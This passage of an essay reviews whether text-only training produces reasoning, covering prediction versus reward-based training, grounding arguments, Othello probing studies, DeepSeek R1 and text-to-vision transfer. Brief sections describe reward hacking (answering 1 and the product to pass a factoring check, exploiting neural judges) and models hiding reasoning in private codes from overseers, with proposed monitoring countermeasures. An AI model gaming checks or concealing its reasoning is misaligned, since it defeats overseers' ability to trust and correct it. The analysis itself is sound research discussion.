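Christiano also objected to Yudkowsky's statement that the training task is harder than being a human. We can infer little about a system from the difficulty of its task unless we also know how well it does the task. A perfect score may be enormously hard to reach, but no GPT is anywhere near one. Christiano compared this to a game of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is harder than most of mathematics, but a player can win a third of the time by guessing at random.

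Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, made a related objection under Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that human brains also predict what their senses will report next, and that this task has no upper limit either. One of his friends worked on the data that led to the discovery of the Higgs particle, which Kulveit thought took a brain that could predict the combined results of a very large number of particle collisions. Since both tasks are unlimited, he argued, comparing their difficulty isn't informative. People and GPTs differ instead in which data they predict and how they spend limited resources on it. He pointed out that some people also try to predict winning lottery numbers, and that we can't judge how clever they are from the impossibility of the task. Likewise, a model with limited resources would be unwise to spend much effort on predicting someone's random errors.

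Kulveit agreed that prediction doesn't stop at human level, so his objection doesn't refute Yudkowsky's main conclusion. But it does weaken any argument that a GPT has learned something because a perfect GPT would need to know it.

The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* uses the comparison with brains to argue that people who dismiss language models as mere predictors confuse the process that shaped a system with the way it works. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem is thinking about maths. Similarly, a child may learn addition partly because it helps predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child then simply adds. The essay concludes that training a network for prediction can also produce ordinary thinking.

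This is a convincing reply to the word "merely", because a simple objective can produce a complicated mechanism, and researchers have found some odd ones inside language models. But the analogy shows only that prediction can lead to reasoning, since brains predict different things than language models do, and evolution shaped them for the task. The essay acknowledges that the particular prediction task could produce important differences.

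Kulveit's *Bridging Predictive Minds* describes one such difference. It compares language models with active inference, a theory in which animals perceive and act to reduce their prediction errors, and finds that the models mostly fit the theory but lack a tight loop between acting on the world and perceiving the results. A child who knocks over a cup sees it fall, whereas a model in its basic training is given text about cups that other people knocked over, and its predictions don't change what comes next. A coding agent at a command line has part of this loop because it receives the result of each command. It can use those results for the rest of the task, but its parameters won't change unless its developers later train it on the record.

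### Rewarding results

Outcome-based reinforcement learning gives a much more direct incentive to reason than training on human text does, because it rewards a correct final answer. The tokens leading up to that answer no longer have to match anything a person wrote.

Rewarding a model for correct answers, rather than for predicting text, changes the factoring problem considerably. A developer can make every training problem a factoring problem, so the reward is no longer spread over a billion tokens of other text. The model can also write out its attempts at division before it answers, whereas in prediction it must produce the factor immediately after the product, using the fixed amount of computation available for each token. Checking the answer takes little computation, because a program only has to multiply two numbers.

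The model still needs some initial success for training to reinforce. If it guesses among 404 million primes, a thousand attempts give it about a 1 in 400,000 chance of being right even once. There are only 143 three-digit primes, so a thousand guesses among them would produce about seven correct answers. A developer could start there, let the model improve, and move on to longer numbers. Training on text prediction usually provides this initial success on a larger scale, because a model trained on many worked solutions already succeeds occasionally.

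A model can also pass the check without reasoning. If the program checks only that the two numbers multiply to the product, the model can answer with 1 and the product itself. Training would reinforce that answer as strongly as a real factorisation, and probably sooner, because it is much easier to find. The developer can require both numbers to be prime, but it is hard to anticipate every such trick in less clearly defined problems.

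Such checks exist for only some subjects. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, the AI researcher Yann LeCun notes that a computer can run programs and check mathematical proofs, but that a person has to judge most other outputs. Outcome-based training therefore rewards reasoning most strongly in mathematics and code, and only experiments can show whether skill gained there carries over to other subjects.

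Some AI safety researchers think that rewarding text models for results makes them considerably more dangerous than training them only to predict text. Prediction training gives little reward for surpassing people, since the text was mostly written at human level. It also doesn't directly reward planning many steps ahead, because it scores each token against a text that somebody else has already written. And if a program chains many of a predictor's answers together to solve a longer problem, people can read the intermediate steps. Rewarding results instead favours planning and any strategy that works, including strategies no human has used. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the intermediate text means what it appears to mean, so a model might come to use familiar words as a private code if that helped it reach the answer.

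The argument is about how an agent is trained, which can vary while the agent remains text-only. Two agents with the same inputs, outputs and connected tools could still differ in how dangerous they are, because one learned only to predict and the other learned to get results.

Yudkowsky's essay points out that the loss never stops rewarding better prediction, which partly answers the claim that predictors are under little pressure to surpass people. The factoring figures suggest that the two views are compatible, because the pressure exists but may be too weak to matter in practice for rare and difficult skills. A developer who rewards results, however, can make it as strong as they like.

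The more serious reply is that written reasoning is easier to oversee than reasoning inside the network. Suppose a large model and a smaller one answer arithmetic questions equally well. The large one answers at once, and nobody can see how it got there. The smaller one has been rewarded for results and writes out several lines of working first. Supporters of outcome-based training would prefer the smaller model because they can read at least part of what it does. They suggest discouraging private codes by having another program rephrase the working as the model writes it, which would destroy any message hidden in the choice of words. They also suggest letting one model reason without any penalty for saying alarming things, so that it has no reason to hide them, and having a separate model write what the user sees.

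Critics answer that people can get written reasoning from a pure predictor too, by asking for it. They also reject comparing two equally capable models, because rewarding results mainly makes models more capable. This seems right as an objection to developing the method at all, but if developers are going to reach a given level of ability anyway, it still makes sense to prefer visible reasoning. Both sides agree that written reasoning, like an agent's written plans, doesn't always match what drives the model. Neither can settle by argument how often this mismatch occurs or whether training makes it worse.

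### What language leaves out

Another objection is that text contains the wrong kind of knowledge, however a model trains on it. *AI and the limits of language*, by the philosopher Jacob Browning and LeCun (2022), is the best-known version. It describes language as one of several ways to compress information, good at expressing separate objects and their relations but poor at irregular shapes, motion and skilled movement. A musical score and a recording, for example, hold different information about a piece, and neither gives anyone the ability to play it.

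Browning and LeCun also think that language transmits very little by itself. "The box was in the pen" makes sense only to someone who knows that boxes fit in playpens and not in ink pens. People understand each other because they already share much knowledge that isn't in words. Browning and LeCun cite research on children's reading, which suggests that what a child already knows about a topic matters more for comprehension than general reading strategies do. A model trained on text has to recover that background from other text, so it ends up with a shallow understanding of everything, like a student who has picked up the jargon. They concluded that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, however long it was trained.

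Browning and LeCun nevertheless accept that the training loss rewards reasoning and that models learn some of it. A puzzle usually has a few right answers and an unlimited number of wrong ones, so a model that must keep predicting the right one has to learn how to solve it. They say this brings some genuine understanding, and they list logic puzzles and word problems among the skills a model acquires. But they dispute how general that reasoning is.

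Several of their examples are out of date. They wrote that models had a memory of roughly a paragraph, but current models can take in whole books. They also wrote that a model could explain long division without being able to do it. In October 2026, LeCun himself told an audience in Seoul that language models excel at predictable sequences such as coding and mathematics, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). He now emphasises what AI can't do in the physical world. He said that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and that no car drives itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in hours.

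LeCun's explanation of that gap is more technical than the one from 2022. A language model chooses from a limited vocabulary, so it can assign a probability to every possible next token. Nobody knows how to do this for every possible next video frame, because there are far too many and most of the detail can't be predicted from earlier frames. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun says he worked on video prediction for at least ten years and was surprised that a method as simple as predicting the next token worked so well for text. He now favours systems that learn an abstract description of a scene and predict how it will change, much as a physicist predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

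LeCun wants AI systems to have a world model, which predicts how an action the system is considering would change the present state of the world. A system with such a model can predict the results of actions before taking them and search for a sequence that reaches its goal. He says a pure language model does no such search. He grants that some systems have the language model write many candidate answers and use another network to pick the best, but he regards this as a primitive form of search and no longer counts these systems as pure language models.

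LeCun's point about video explains why learning from video is hard, but it doesn't show that text lacks the knowledge a planner needs. Text contains many records of actions and their results. A log of commands and the computer's replies repeatedly shows a state, an action and the next state, so training a model to predict such logs rewards learning something like a world model of computers. The model may learn far less about how a wet glass slips. On this view, a text-trained model should be better at running servers than kitchens, which is roughly the pattern LeCun describes.

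The Vietnamese article *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* reports Yann LeCun's estimate of how much data models and children receive. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received visual information at about two megabytes a second, or roughly 100 terabytes in total. So a small child has seen at least as much data as the model has read. But what a child sees is nearly identical from one moment to the next, so the amount of data is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from it. People born blind also learn to reason without any visual data. The comparison is better evidence that text isn't the only large source of data than that reasoning requires vision.

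At a lecture in Paris in September 2026, LeCun rejected the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, partly because he thinks language models are too limited to threaten humanity, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he criticises agents that act without being able to predict the outcome, and says this might be dangerous. The two views are consistent if he means that such agents will cause accidents but not catastrophes. But they suggest that weak reasoning doesn't make an agent with real permissions safe. LeCun also has an interest in the dispute, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models.

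### A thinker without senses

Some versions of the grounding objection hold that a system without senses can't think at all. Language models lack senses, the argument goes, and genuine thought requires senses, so language models lack genuine thought. David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, lays out this argument in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) and mainly disputes the premise that thought requires senses.

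Chalmers asks whether there could be a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna similarly imagined a man created floating in empty space who could not see anything or feel his own limbs, but would still be aware that he exists. Chalmers begins with a being that thinks only about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many primes. We can conceive of such a being without contradiction, and he holds that whatever we can conceive in this way is possible unless there is reason to reject the inference.

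To defeat this case, Chalmers argues, someone would have to discover that all thought, not just some of it, depends on the senses, the body or the surroundings. The concept of red may well contain something sensory, but this is much less plausible for the concept of two. Even if every human concept did have a sensory basis, that wouldn't rule out other kinds of thinker whose concepts don't. He calls his case a brisk overview and accepts that later research might reveal a hidden connection between thought and sensing.

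Someone who doubts that conceivability is a guide to possibility can reject that step of the argument. Even so, it is hard to see why a proof about primes wouldn't count as reasoning because its author has never seen anything. The claim that all reasoning requires senses looks too strong, and people who want to show that language models can't reason need another argument.

Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker couldn't fully grasp redness or pain, or know how to ride a bicycle. It could understand space as mathematics describes it, but perhaps not as people experience it. A being that could also read and write would do better. After reading enough sentences about Barack Obama, it could think about Obama himself, because the people who used the name were connected to him. Most human readers are in the same position with historical figures they never met.

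He doesn't claim that language models actually think, and he sets aside other arguments against the idea, such as those that appeal to biology or consciousness. His conclusion could be true even if existing models only match surface patterns. It also doesn't imply that training produces reasoning, since next-token prediction may not produce a thinker even if one is possible.

Chalmers agrees with Browning and LeCun that a text-trained system may handle abstract problems and lack bodily skill, but disagrees with them about how much that lack matters. He argues that if developers gave a text model all the information in another model's training images, written out as text, the two should do about equally well on questions asked in words, provided that both were powerful enough. Early comparisons between text-only and multimodal models were consistent with his argument.

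The condition about equal information is hard to meet, however. People don't write down everything a photograph contains, and they write down even less of what their hands do when they catch a falling cup. Browning and LeCun could accept Chalmers's whole argument and still expect a model trained on existing text to be bad at catching cups. Nobody can work out from first principles how bad it would be or how much extra training would fix the problem, because both depend on what the existing text contains.

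## Experiments on models trained only on text

Researchers often can't tell from a model's answers whether it has represented the situation behind a question or only learned which answers usually follow. They can learn more by examining the numbers inside the model, and probing is a standard way to do this.

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. To probe a network, a researcher runs many inputs through it and records the activations at one layer, along with a fact about each input that nobody gave the network. The researcher then trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the fact from the activations, and tests it on new inputs. If the probe predicts the fact accurately, the activations must contain it in some form.

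A flexible probe may succeed by computing the fact itself, so researchers also test it on an untrained network with random parameters, where it should do much worse. A network may also contain information that it never uses. To check for this, researchers change the activations partway through the network's calculation until the probe's output indicates a different fact, then see whether the network's output changes to match.

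### A board recovered from lists of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which discs are black.

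Li and colleagues trained a small eight-layer GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. They wrote each game as a list of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, so it had to learn which squares are neighbours from the lists alone. Its top-ranked next move was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterwards. Memorised games can't explain this, because a model trained without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on games that weren't in its training data.

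They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. A two-layer probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares at the best layer of the trained network, compared with about 26% on an untrained one. To test whether the model used this information, they altered its activations until the probe's output for a square changed, for example from white to black. If the model relied on its record of the board, its predicted legal moves should then fit the altered board. Measured against that board, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors over 1,000 cases, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method also worked on positions that no legal game can reach, where average errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have seen those positions in training, so this result is hard to explain as recall.

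Simpler probes, which only add up the activations with fixed weights, were wrong about at least 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found the reason. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. If it stores +1 for "mine", that +1 means black on Black's turn and white on White's, so no fixed weighting of it can give the colour. When the researchers changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", simple probes worked, and simple vector arithmetic on the activations was enough to control the model's moves. So when a probe fails, the network may still hold the information in a form the researcher didn't test for.

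Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and learned very similar features of it.

The Othello experiments establish that predicting the next token can produce a working representation of something that never appears in the data. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Every game in the main training set followed the same few rules on the same board, and few shortcuts would have predicted legal moves as well as tracking the discs. Even in Othello, the results were weaker with human games. A model trained on championship matches predicted an illegal move 5.17% of the time, and the best probe of it misclassified 9.4% of squares. That model was trained on only about 112,000 games, so it is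 unclear whether the type of game or the amount of data caused the weaker results.

### Colour and direction in ordinary language

Li and colleagues cite earlier signs of the same thing in models trained on ordinary writing. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou and colleagues examined the activations of BERT, an early text model from Google, and found that its arrangement of colours is geometrically related to a standard three-dimensional colour space. In such an arrangement, orange would be closer to red than to blue, as it is to the eye. Models can probably learn this from text because people describe things as reddish orange and almost never as bluish orange.

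Relations of this kind don't determine what any one colour looks like. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Patel and Pavlick used prompts to get language models to map concepts such as colours and directions onto a representation of a world. Such a prompt might contain a room drawn as a grid of characters, with a few positions labelled "left" or "right" and a new position for the model to label. If a few labelled examples are enough for the model to get the new label right, it already had most of the structure and lacked only the link to a particular scene. Li and colleagues note that the world models in these studies are relatively simple.

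The more recent *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* compares models' estimates of how strongly people associate colours with 70 concepts. The average correlation with human ratings was just under 0.4 for the text model Qwen-3 and 0.50 for its vision-language counterpart, Qwen-3 VL. The two are closely matched in size, design and the text they learned from, so the difference is probably due to the images. Text alone still gave roughly three quarters of the correlation. Having images in the training data doesn't guarantee a better result, since OpenCLIP, which also learned from images paired with text, did no better than text-only Qwen-3. GPT-4 did better than all three.

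### Ratings of what people sense and do

If grounding matters for concepts, text-only models should differ most from people on concepts that most involve the senses and the body. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* explains the reasoning behind testing this: if text-only and grounded systems represent concepts in the same way, there is little basis for saying that grounding matters for concepts.

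*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with existing human ratings. People had judged, for example, how exciting a word is, and how much they experience a flower by smelling it or through actions of the torso. The models were given the same instructions. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had been trained only on language, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also been trained on images.

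People don't fully agree on these ratings, so Xu and colleagues compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well pairs of people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no credible evidence that the model did worse than a person.

| Model | Training data | General and emotional (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
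| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text, images, video | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Neither text-only model reached the human standard on any sensory or motor dimension. They did much better on qualities such as how pleasant a word is, where GPT-3.5's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.90. Xu and colleagues suggest that the motor results may have been poor because people seldom write about movement, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. Better text could fix a shortage of descriptions but might not make up for the lack of a body.

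In the commentary *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) praise this use of language models to separate what language and the senses contribute to concepts. The separation is only partial, however. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on dimensions that people associate with vision. The strength of that association explained about 70% of the variation in the improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. GPT-4's ratings of taste also improved, from 2.79 standard deviations below agreement between people to 0.05. Human ratings of taste are almost unrelated to ratings of vision, so something other than images probably caused at least that part of the improvement. Xu and colleagues themselves say that companies disclose too little about training to isolate the effect of images.

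Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 newer models on abstract words such as "justice". They asked each model to list four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 nouns, rather than to give ratings. They sorted the answers into sensory or motor, emotional, social, and purely verbal associations. Models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. The researchers also compared how often models and people used each category for each word. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while the estimated correlation between groups of people was 0.97. Larger models were not reliably closer to people.

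When the same models rated nouns on 14 named dimensions, including colour, touch and emotion, the best scored 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89. Larger models did better. So the models have much of this information but use it as people do only when prompted for it. The models in the free-listing test included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which accept images, so a lack of images can't be the whole explanation.

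Models can also learn some of the missing knowledge directly from text. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites evidence that further training on some of the human sensory ratings can substantially improve a model's estimates for other words. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) extends this kind of test to Dutch words and to questions and answers. The added ratings are just words and numbers, though people with senses had to produce them. None of these rating tests measures reasoning, since a model could misjudge how much people use their torsos to experience a flower and still solve an equation.

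### Training with rewards for correct answers

The best-documented case of strong reasoning from text is R1-Zero, a model by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had been trained to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. DeepSeek then applied outcome-based reinforcement learning, skipping the usual step of first training the model on worked solutions.

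For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program compared the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, and ran submitted code against tests. A second reward of equal weight encouraged the model to separate its reasoning from its answer, but nothing graded the reasoning itself. DeepSeek did not use another neural network as a judge for these tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges.

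The training algorithm scores each answer relative to the others in its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where r is the answer's own reward. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ignore the reward for format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they are all equally good and the model learns nothing about correctness from the question. As with factoring, the method needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds.

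DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps with 32 questions each, which amounts to about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives 71.0% instead of 77.9%, a figure that the paper has since revised.)

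The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as it checked its work and tried alternatives more often. Partway through training, it suddenly began to write "wait" far more often while reconsidering a step. It also mixed English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning, a mild version of the private code that some safety researchers worry about. DeepSeek later added a reward for staying in one language, which made the model slightly less accurate.

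DeepSeek trained the final model, R1, in several more stages. The first used thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and produced the intermediate version in the table. Later stages alternated further reinforcement learning with training on written examples.

| Test | R1-Zero | After readable examples | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
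| Codeforces programming contests, percentile | 80.4 | 84.5 | 96.3 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general writing | 24.7% | 50.1% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero did nearly as well as R1 in mathematics, and better in graduate-level science, but it was poor at following instructions and at writing. So rewarding correct answers in mathematics, code and logic didn't make it good at everything. DeepSeek says reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing.

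The base model's training data complicates the claim that R1-Zero's reasoning came from rewards. DeepSeek says that the web pages in that data included a lot of mathematics and code, which let the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek did not add these deliberately, but R1-Zero may have learned some of its reasoning from them. If any of those models had been trained on images, a little of what they learned from images could have reached R1 through their answers.

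### Whether the rewards add new reasoning

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether such training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

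pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves one in 10% of attempts and the other in 2%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the easier problem in 90% of attempts and never solves the harder one.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The model looks far better after training when it is allowed one attempt, but allowing a hundred attempts reveals that it has lost the ability to solve the harder problem.

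Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and problems that include images, mainly in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

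With so many attempts, a model might get the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23. Luck is even less plausible in programming, where a solution has to pass every test.

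They also reported that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, and concluded that the reasoning was already in the base model. This evidence is limited, since it comes from 16 answers to each of two problems. They got a different result from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from reasoning written by a stronger one. A model trained on R1's written reasoning outperformed its base model however many attempts the two were given. Training on text can therefore extend what a model can solve, provided a person or another model has already written out the reasoning.

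Several researchers have replied that pass@k with many attempts is a poor test for new abilities. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that the score hardly rises when a model improves on a problem it already solves occasionally. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is another name for this kind of training.) A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of eight is practically certain to solve it at least once in 256. Further training on that problem can't raise its score, but it can narrow the model's range of approaches and make the model worse at other problems. In one of their experiments, extending training from five passes through the problems to twenty raised the single-attempt score from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the score with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

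Chen and colleagues also looked for problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, though a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. This is weaker evidence of new reasoning than it seems, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has about a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The base model could probably already solve some of these problems occasionally. In their other, more convincing experiment, they trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, so training could only discourage wrong answers. The trained model's score with 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

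*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains why ordinary training can make a model lose abilities. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, there is an 85% chance that eight attempts will all fail. Training may then commit the model to a wrong approach before the model produces the right one. According to the paper, the losses occur mainly on problems that the base model rarely solves.

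The distinction between new and improved abilities may be misleading. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) emphasises that errors compound over a long chain of reasoning. If a solution needs 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete the solution about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, it will succeed about once in 13. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that it almost never solved before. For an agent that has to complete a long task, this improvement matters more than whether the steps were new.

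Other recent work is divided. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned to combine skills from their earlier training, but considers it unclear how far they can learn completely new ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, calls the debate unresolved. It suggests that rewards mostly improve selection where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its ability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines models' internal representations of arithmetic errors. It concludes that training changes the final choice of output but leaves those representations largely unchanged, which supports Yue and colleagues, at least for arithmetic.

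If Yue and colleagues are right, the base models had learned most of the necessary reasoning from predicting text, before anyone rewarded them for correct answers. But an ability that appears once in a hundred attempts is useful only if something can pick out the successful attempt. A coding agent can often do this by running tests, but a person asking for medical advice can't. Rewards seem to have made existing reasoning reliable enough to use, though it is uncertain how often they also produced new reasoning.

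### Comparing text-only models with multimodal ones

R1 reached a high standard in mathematics and programming after training on text, with programs checking its answers. DeepSeek released the model's weights, so other researchers can test it. This result doesn't establish whether training on images as well would have improved its reasoning. Finding out would require an experiment, and comparing an open text-only model with a multimodal one released at about the same time is a poor substitute.

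Suppose the multimodal model scores 85% on a set of written mathematics problems and the text-only model scores 80%. Images might explain the difference, but so might more computing power, better mathematical text or longer reinforcement learning. A tie wouldn't show that images are useless either, because the images might have made up for weaker text. These other effects can be large. R1's AIME score changed by about 20 percentage points between stages of its development that used no images.

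Closely matched pairs such as Qwen-3 and Qwen-3 VL are much more informative, but the colour study tested associations rather than reasoning. Researchers can also avoid mixed training data by using older, simpler methods. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) uses static word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. These embeddings are a clean way to test what information text contains, but they can't solve problems, so they can't show whether training on text produces general reasoning.

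Even an experiment designed to compare a text-only model with one that also trains on images would have to match either their computing power or their text. If both use the same computing power, the model that trains on images has less left for text, but if both process the same text, it gets extra training. Matching computing power helps a researcher decide how to spend a fixed budget. To learn whether images teach anything that improves written reasoning, a researcher needs to match the text and ideally add a third model that uses the extra computation on more text.

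## Experiments on transfer from text to images, sound and robots

Researchers can more directly measure what text contributes to other abilities by training a language model on text alone and adding vision afterwards. They can vary the text, keep the image training fixed, and compare the results.

The added component, a vision encoder, turns each patch of a picture into a list of numbers. A language model has learned to process only lists that represent words, so developers add a small network, the projector, to convert the encoder's lists into a form the model can use. They first train only the projector, on captioned pictures, so that the language model gives the right caption a higher probability. Then they train the language model too, on questions about pictures.

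In *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), Han, Tong and colleagues at Meta and the University of Oxford built models this way. They trained the language models from scratch on text, so none had processed an image before the encoder was added. A typical model had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 30 billion tokens, roughly one five-hundredth as many as the base model for DeepSeek's R1. Each model was then trained on the same one million captioned pictures, followed by the same 3.5 million examples of instructions and answers, 2 million of which included a picture. The researchers ran over 100 experiments, which took 500,000 hours of GPU time, and scored the results on 16 public image tests.

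### Which kinds of text help with pictures

Han and colleagues trained 16 language models, each on a single kind of text. The models that did best on tests of counting, spatial relations and visual puzzles were trained on code, mathematics or academic writing, or on text full of description, such as writing about food and the arts. The researchers then used another language model to label passages by content so that they could vary the proportions of reasoning-heavy text and visual description. Scores kept rising until reasoning-heavy text made up about three quarters of the mix. Visual description helped at first, but adding more soon made little difference.

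Code helps a model with pictures more than descriptions of scenes do. A likely explanation is that the model needs some descriptive text to learn the words for things, but after that the encoder supplies what a particular scene looks like. The encoder can't supply the steps for working out which of five boxes is farthest from the door, and code and mathematics contain many examples of following steps.

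Broad web text was the best preparation for perception, such as recognising an object or reading small print, especially when the object was small. No narrower category of text consistently helped. Perception also depended more on the image training. When Han and colleagues removed the examples for practising perception, scores for reading text and charts and for general recognition fell most. They also tried two other encoders, both trained on pictures without captions. Scores on the reasoning-heavy tests rose with the share of reasoning text whichever encoder they used, while scores on the perception tests showed no common pattern.

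Han and colleagues conclude that training on text helps a model with vision in at least two separate ways, one involving perception and the other reasoning. Part of their evidence comes from correlations between test scores across 105 models. Scores for general recognition correlated at 0.37 with those for reading text and charts, and scores for scientific questions correlated at 0.33 with those for counting and puzzles, but correlations between the two pairs were very weak or slightly negative. A correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation, so the groupings are loose, and the researchers call the division a simplification.

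They then trained two larger models, each with 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The first was trained on the mix that had worked best for language, about 33% of which was reasoning-heavy text. The second was trained on a mix with more code and mathematics, which raised that share to 52%.

| Image tests | Mix chosen for language | Mix with more code and mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| General recognition | 46.9% | 49.6% |
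| Reading text and charts | 21.5% | 23.6% |
| Scientific and mathematical questions | 28.4% | 29.0% |
| Counting, space and visual puzzles | 46.3% | 46.6% |

The second model did better on all four groups, but its largest gains were in perception, the opposite of what the smaller experiments would suggest. It also predicted text better, so it may just have been a better language model. Each mix had only one run, so some of the difference could be chance. The evidence that code and mathematics help with pictures is therefore stronger than the evidence about which visual skills they help.

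The effects were also small. Average scores ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7% across the mixes Han and colleagues tried in their search for the best proportions. In another test, they had a separate language model judge the models' explanations of their answers. Raising the share of code reasoning in the training text from zero to 100% increased the proportion of sound explanations from 4.5% to still only 9.5%, and the average length from about 8 words to 53. The researchers acknowledge that some of the extra length may be a style picked up from code.

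They also compared how language models and vision models organise their representations. They took captioned pictures from Wikipedia and found each caption's 20 nearest neighbours in the language model and each picture's 20 nearest neighbours in a vision model. The score is the average share of neighbours common to both lists, so a caption and picture with 5 of 20 neighbours in common would score 0.25. Scores generally rose as the share of reasoning text in the training data grew to 75%, then fell at 100%, perhaps because the model then lacked words for what the pictures showed. This is modest evidence that a model can learn some of the structure of the visible world from text alone.

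### Reasoning trained on text and tested on images

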